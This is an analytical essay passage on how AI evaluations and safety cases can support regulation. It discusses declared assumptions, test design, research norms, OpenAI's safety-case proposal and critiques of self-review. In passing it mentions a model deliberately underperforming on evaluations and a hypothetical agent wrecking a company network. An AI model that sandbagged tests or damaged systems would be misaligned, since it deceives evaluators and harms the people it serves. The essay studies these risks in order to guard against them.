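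The two groups disagree less than this suggests, since both want rules that uncover evidence. They differ mainly on how dangerous it is to require too much proof before regulating. Casper and his co-authors are right that waiting for evidence isn't a neutral policy, because it treats a missed danger as less harmful than an unnecessary rule. But evidence of a possible danger doesn't justify every rule that might reduce it.

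Rudner's argument about the consequences of error applies to rules as well as to models. Requiring a developer to publish its test plan and results is a fairly light burden, so a modest chance of serious harm is enough to justify it. Blocking a release is a much heavier burden and needs stronger evidence. A legislature can therefore adopt disclosure rules while the tests are still poor, then use the published results to help decide whether the tests are good enough to support stricter rules.

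## Proposals to fix the argument instead of the test

A developer can publish its test plan and every result without explaining why the results support its claim. The chemistry company could replace its 100 questions every year, and each time it would need to give the same explanation of why a high score makes a model suitable as a study aid. Several recent proposals allow tests to keep changing and aim to fix the explanation in advance, or at least its form.

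### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. They start from the way developers usually test a model for danger. Evaluators think of ways the model could cause harm, design safer tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, they conclude that it is probably safe to release. That conclusion needs at least three assumptions:

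- The evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause harm, including any that the model might find by itself.
- A model that fails the stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one. This is false if there is another way to do the dangerous task.
- The evaluators got the model to show everything it can do. They may not have if they used poor prompts, or if the model deliberately did badly.

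Active Site explicitly stated its assumption that nobody could build a virus without completing all three of its core laboratory tasks, so a virologist who knows a way around one of them can dispute it.

Predicting whether the next model will be dangerous requires seven assumptions. Evaluators must assume that they can foresee new kinds of threat, identify early warning abilities that always appear before the dangerous ones, find tasks that really measure those early abilities, and get models to show them fully. They must also assume that a model needs much more computing power to become dangerous than to show the warning signs, because otherwise they won't have time to act. The last two assumptions are that they can track everything that makes models better and that they can turn it into accurate forecasts.

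Anthropic's sixfold buffer, which the company later dropped, assumed a gap of this kind. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in 2023 to justify it, the buffer's weakness would probably have become clear sooner.

The proposal specifies what developers must explain, but not how good the explanation has to be. Outside experts would judge that, and for high-risk systems Barnett and Thiergart would stop development unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They also think several of the assumptions can't currently be justified, especially for models that might cause harm on their own initiative. A regulator that adopted the whole rule would therefore halt some development whatever the tests found. A regulator that only required developers to publish the list of assumptions would still learn a lot, and could decide separately which gaps are serious enough to stop a model.

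### Deriving the test from the claim

Benchmarks also contain assumptions, and *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that these assumptions do damage when nobody examines them. Developers treat the score as the ability and build systems to raise the score. Eventually, people use the ability's name for whatever the benchmark measures and stop noticing what the benchmark leaves out. Kalaitzidis proposes deriving the test from the claim in four steps, before anyone builds a benchmark.

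The worked example is a 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik on "autonomous learning".

1. State the claim. An autonomous learner would adapt through its dealings with the real world, without people having to run its training.
2. Find the theories behind the claim. Dupoux and his co-authors draw on several. One is cybernetics, which treats learning as the correction of errors in real time. The learner acts, its surroundings respond, and the response changes what it does next.
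3. Work out what a system would need if the theory is right. Here it would need a live feedback loop with its surroundings, so a model that stops changing once its developer releases it would not qualify.
4. Check whether the proposed test can tell such a system from one that only looks like it.

Dupoux and his co-authors propose comparing how many trials a system and a person need to learn a new task, and counting how many hours of exposure the system needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that these tests measure how quickly a system reaches a result, not how it gets there. A model might need very few trials because its original training covered something similar.

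A better test would interfere with the feedback and see whether learning suffers. Suppose two systems each master a new video game in 20 attempts, so this first test can't distinguish them. The testers then give them another new game but scramble the scores that appear after each attempt. A system that learns from its scores will need many more attempts, while one that relies on its original training will still need about 20.

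Testers would still have to decide how large a difference counts, and they would have to trust the theory. De Luc derived his test of thermometers from a theory of heat, so its results were only as reliable as that theory. Theories of autonomous learning partly contradict one another, and according to Kalaitzidis, under some of them competence can't be separated from its setting at all. If those theories are right, a general test of autonomous learning would have nothing to measure. Kalaitzidis reasonably counts such disagreement as a finding, but it leaves developers without the test they need.

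The method also works only for claims about how a system does something, while many safety claims are about what it does. If an AI agent wrecks a company's network, it doesn't matter to the company whether the agent reasoned its way in or remembered an old attack. Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability suits such claims better, because it requires only that a model reliably succeeds when it tries. Kalaitzidis accepts the restriction and presents the derived criteria as candidates that researchers still have to test.

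### Asking the people affected

A theory of learning can't determine what a hospital or a railway should want from an AI system. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose asking the people who will use the system or live with its effects. Their answers go into a Context Brief, which defines success and harm for one deployment before anyone chooses a test.

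The brief uses the example of an imaginary rail company with 1,000 employees that is considering an AI tool to rank job applicants, along with a chatbot that staff can ask about each one. A manager wants to know whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, which the brief turns into a measure of productivity. Others worry that staff will lose their own judgement, which it turns into a measure of over-reliance.

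The brief then explains how staff might come to rely too much on the tool. They are short of time, so they may simply accept whoever it ranks first. To find out, evaluators need to know how often staff overrule the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records it. A benchmark can't provide this information because it depends on the staff as much as on the model, so someone has to observe the tool in use.

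Holmes and colleagues leave the final metrics and pass marks to the evaluators. They also leave open whose concerns count most. In their own example, they name job applicants among the people affected, but they describe interviews with personnel staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and leave applicants out of the sample brief's list of stakeholders. An applicant might care most about whether a person ever reads a rejected application, which managers have little reason to ask about.

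The method also lets a language model stand in for people who are hard to reach, although Holmes and colleagues say that learning about informal habits and workarounds usually means talking to someone. Since the case is hypothetical, there is no evidence yet that two teams would write similar briefs for the same company, or that a brief would change what the company decides.

### A code for safety research

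*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) addresses an earlier stage, the research that developers later cite as evidence. It proposes a stricter code than other AI research follows, because safety research often has to rule out rare failures. The code has eight principles, each scored 0, 1 or 2.

| Principle | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Release code and data, or explain what they are withholding and why |
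| Full reporting | Report failures, funding and conflicts of interest, and correct errors publicly |
| Proportionate claims | Claim no more than the measured evidence supports |
| Independent verification | Get another team to reproduce or attack any major safety claim |
| Care of materials | Keep versions of data and models that others can find and use |
| Organised scepticism | Make attempts to break the result a normal part of publishing it |
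| Uncertainty accounting | Keep a list of assumptions, unknowns and remaining risks |
| Decision relevance | Explain what the result does and doesn't imply for a decision |

The duties increase with the importance of the decision a claim is used to support. Someone exploring an idea only has to label guesses as guesses, disclose conflicts of interest and keep a short list of uncertainties. A claim that a company uses to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight principles, including pre-registration, unless there is a documented reason for secrecy. To discourage empty compliance, Navaie would have outsiders check a random selection of the more serious claims.

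The code is less settled than it looks in the table. In Navaie's first list, the eighth principle is "epistemic hygiene", which means exposing bias and separating speculation from fact, but in the scoring guide it is decision relevance. The rule for independent verification also comes in two versions. In the summary, researchers who invite outsiders to check their work get full marks only if there is evidence that someone accepted. In the detailed guide, a clearly defined protocol can replace that evidence, so a paper could get full marks before anyone had verified it.

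Navaie tried the scoring on eight well-known papers, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. A second person scored three of them, and the two scorers agreed on about 20 of the 24 scores. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. This is encouraging, although it comes from three papers scored by people on the same team. It shows that two people can apply the guide in much the same way, but it doesn't show whether high-scoring papers are more often right.

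Every group of papers scored zero for full reporting and for uncertainty accounting. Navaie writes that independent verification was also near zero in every group, but the scores in the accompanying table are between 0.75 and 1 for three of the four. A score of 1 means the researchers checked their own work thoroughly but nobody else checked it.

A separate pilot looked for simpler signs of good practice in ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations in a meaningful way, while none cited an independent check of its main claim. When a search finds no cases in n papers, the upper end of the 95% interval that Navaie uses is

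3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84),

which is 27.8% for ten papers. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in the field.

It may well be rare, but this is thin evidence for it. The interval accounts for chance, but not for mistakes in reading the papers or a poor choice of papers. Navaie had registered a plan to have two people code each paper in a random sample of at least 30. The pilot has 10 papers and one coder, the principal investigator, and Navaie makes clear that it only partly follows the plan. If the full study also finds no cases in 30 papers, the interval's upper limit will fall to about 11%. The measure is also weak because a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it comes out. A study that searched for later replications might find more.

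Navaie also notes that if only one laboratory adopts the code, it takes on costs its competitors avoid. Conferences could remove much of that disadvantage by requiring the same evidence from everyone. Funders could set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets to pay for attempts to refute important results.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is an argument, based on assumptions and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper uses "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

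The case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A careful author also looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence or the connection. Suppose a company claims that "this model gives novices no material help with task T", where T is a dangerous laboratory task. It defines material help as at least doubling a novice's chance of success compared with using the internet alone. A short case might look like this:

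| Line | What the company has to show | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial result | In a randomised trial on a harmless version of T, the whole 95% interval for the effect of the model was below a doubling | Too many people dropped out |
| 2. Task | The model would help no more with T than with the harmless version | T has an extra step that the model is good at |
| 3. People | The participants were like the novices who might attempt T | Real novices would keep trying for longer |
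| 4. Use of the model | Novices elsewhere can't get much more out of the model than the participants did | Somebody finds a better prompt or harness |

If all four lines hold, the claim follows, except for the small chance that the trial's interval is wrong. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to establish the first line.

Six months later, another company releases a new harness for the same model. It stores a record of everything the user has tried, examines photographs of each experiment, and suggests what went wrong. The model hasn't changed, and the trial result still holds for the chat window that participants used, but line 4 now fails. Nobody has shown that novices now get material help, but the first company can no longer justify saying that they don't. Philosophers call this an undercutting defeater. A new trial in which the model tripled novices' success would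 be a rebutting defeater, because it would be evidence that the claim is false.

The company could repeat the trial with the new harness, which would take months. It could instead compare the old and new harnesses on a quicker task, such as diagnosing failed experiments from photographs, but it would then also have to argue that this comparison predicts how much the model helps in a laboratory. Or it could limit its claim to people using its own chat window and stop other software from using the model.

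This problem was foreseeable because two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The company could have written down beforehand what would make it reconsider line 4, such as any available harness that raises the model's score on the photograph test by ten points. That would settle when the company must doubt its claim, but leave it free to choose the next test.

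### Safety cases before training continues

Companies have mostly discussed safety cases as something to finish before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes applying the idea earlier, so that developers would need structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

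The timing makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, since a safety case written just before release can't prevent an accident during earlier testing.

According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's Chinese news report on the proposal, another team member must write a dissent report on each case, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. Auditors must get enough access to check whether the argument holds. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company has to start its procedure for pausing all affected runs.

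The pause rule plays the same role for training as the harness condition does for the imaginary company. It requires a pause when there is a serious reason to doubt the argument, even without proof that the model is dangerous. People still have to decide which problems "might" invalidate a case, and they will do so while an expensive run is on hold.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure that the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far ahead of present practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. On 18 November, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Seven weeks earlier, it had described full safety cases as something to work towards. OpenAI may have made quick progress, or it may now use the term for less rigorous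 documents. An outsider would need to read one of its safety cases to know.

### Objections and replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and to explain away the rest. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for some 30 years. A team that has watched its model pass every earlier test could easily make the same mistake.

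The best reply is to have someone else try to prove the case wrong, which is the purpose of OpenAI's dissent report. Navaie would also reward outsiders for finding flaws. Critics can still miss flaws, especially if they learn about the system only from the people whose argument they are attacking. They are more likely to find them if they can run their own tests.

A safety case can also look more certain than it is, because each line seems well supported and nobody has worked out how confident to be in the whole. Suppose reviewers put the chance that each line of the novice case is wrong at 5%, 10%, 5% and 20%. Whether or not those errors are related,

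chance that all four lines hold ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 60%.

If the errors are independent, the chance that every line holds is about 65%. Even if they aren't, it can't be higher than 80%, because of line 4. The claim might still be true if a line fails, so this is not the probability that the model is safe. But a company that can accept only a 1% risk couldn't rely on this argument alone.

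Some engineers would reply that such numbers are guesses. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie thinks AI safety lacks the failure records to support any comparable target. Navaie recommends asking experts some questions with known answers and giving more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. However, an expert who does well on those questions may still be wrong about a new kind of model. Even rough figures help the company decide where to work next, though. Halving the doubt about line 4 would help twice as much as removing all the doubt about line 1.

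The last objection is that developers would be judging their own arguments. OpenAI's vetoes partly answer this. If each of three leaders would miss a fatal flaw half the time, and they judge independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. A developer shopping for an auditor, by contrast, needs only one to pass its argument. But leaders of one company see much the same information and share an interest in the next model, so the real improvement would be smaller.

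Outside reviewers have fewer of those interests, but they depend on what the company lets them see and say. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, assessed OpenAI's safety systems from inside. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers. It says it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The three dispute this and fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to close off independent oversight. Whoever is right, employees asked to write a dissent report will want to know what protection they have.

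David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has left the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blames a culture of rushing from one launch to the next, which he thinks new rules alone won't fix. OpenAI replies that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a hurried team could complete every part of a safety case and still do it badly. Publishing the case would help, because critics without a launch deadline could take their time examining it. When a company has good reason to keep details secret, Navaie proposes that it show them to approved outsiders and publish a record of what it withheld, why, and when it will reconsider.
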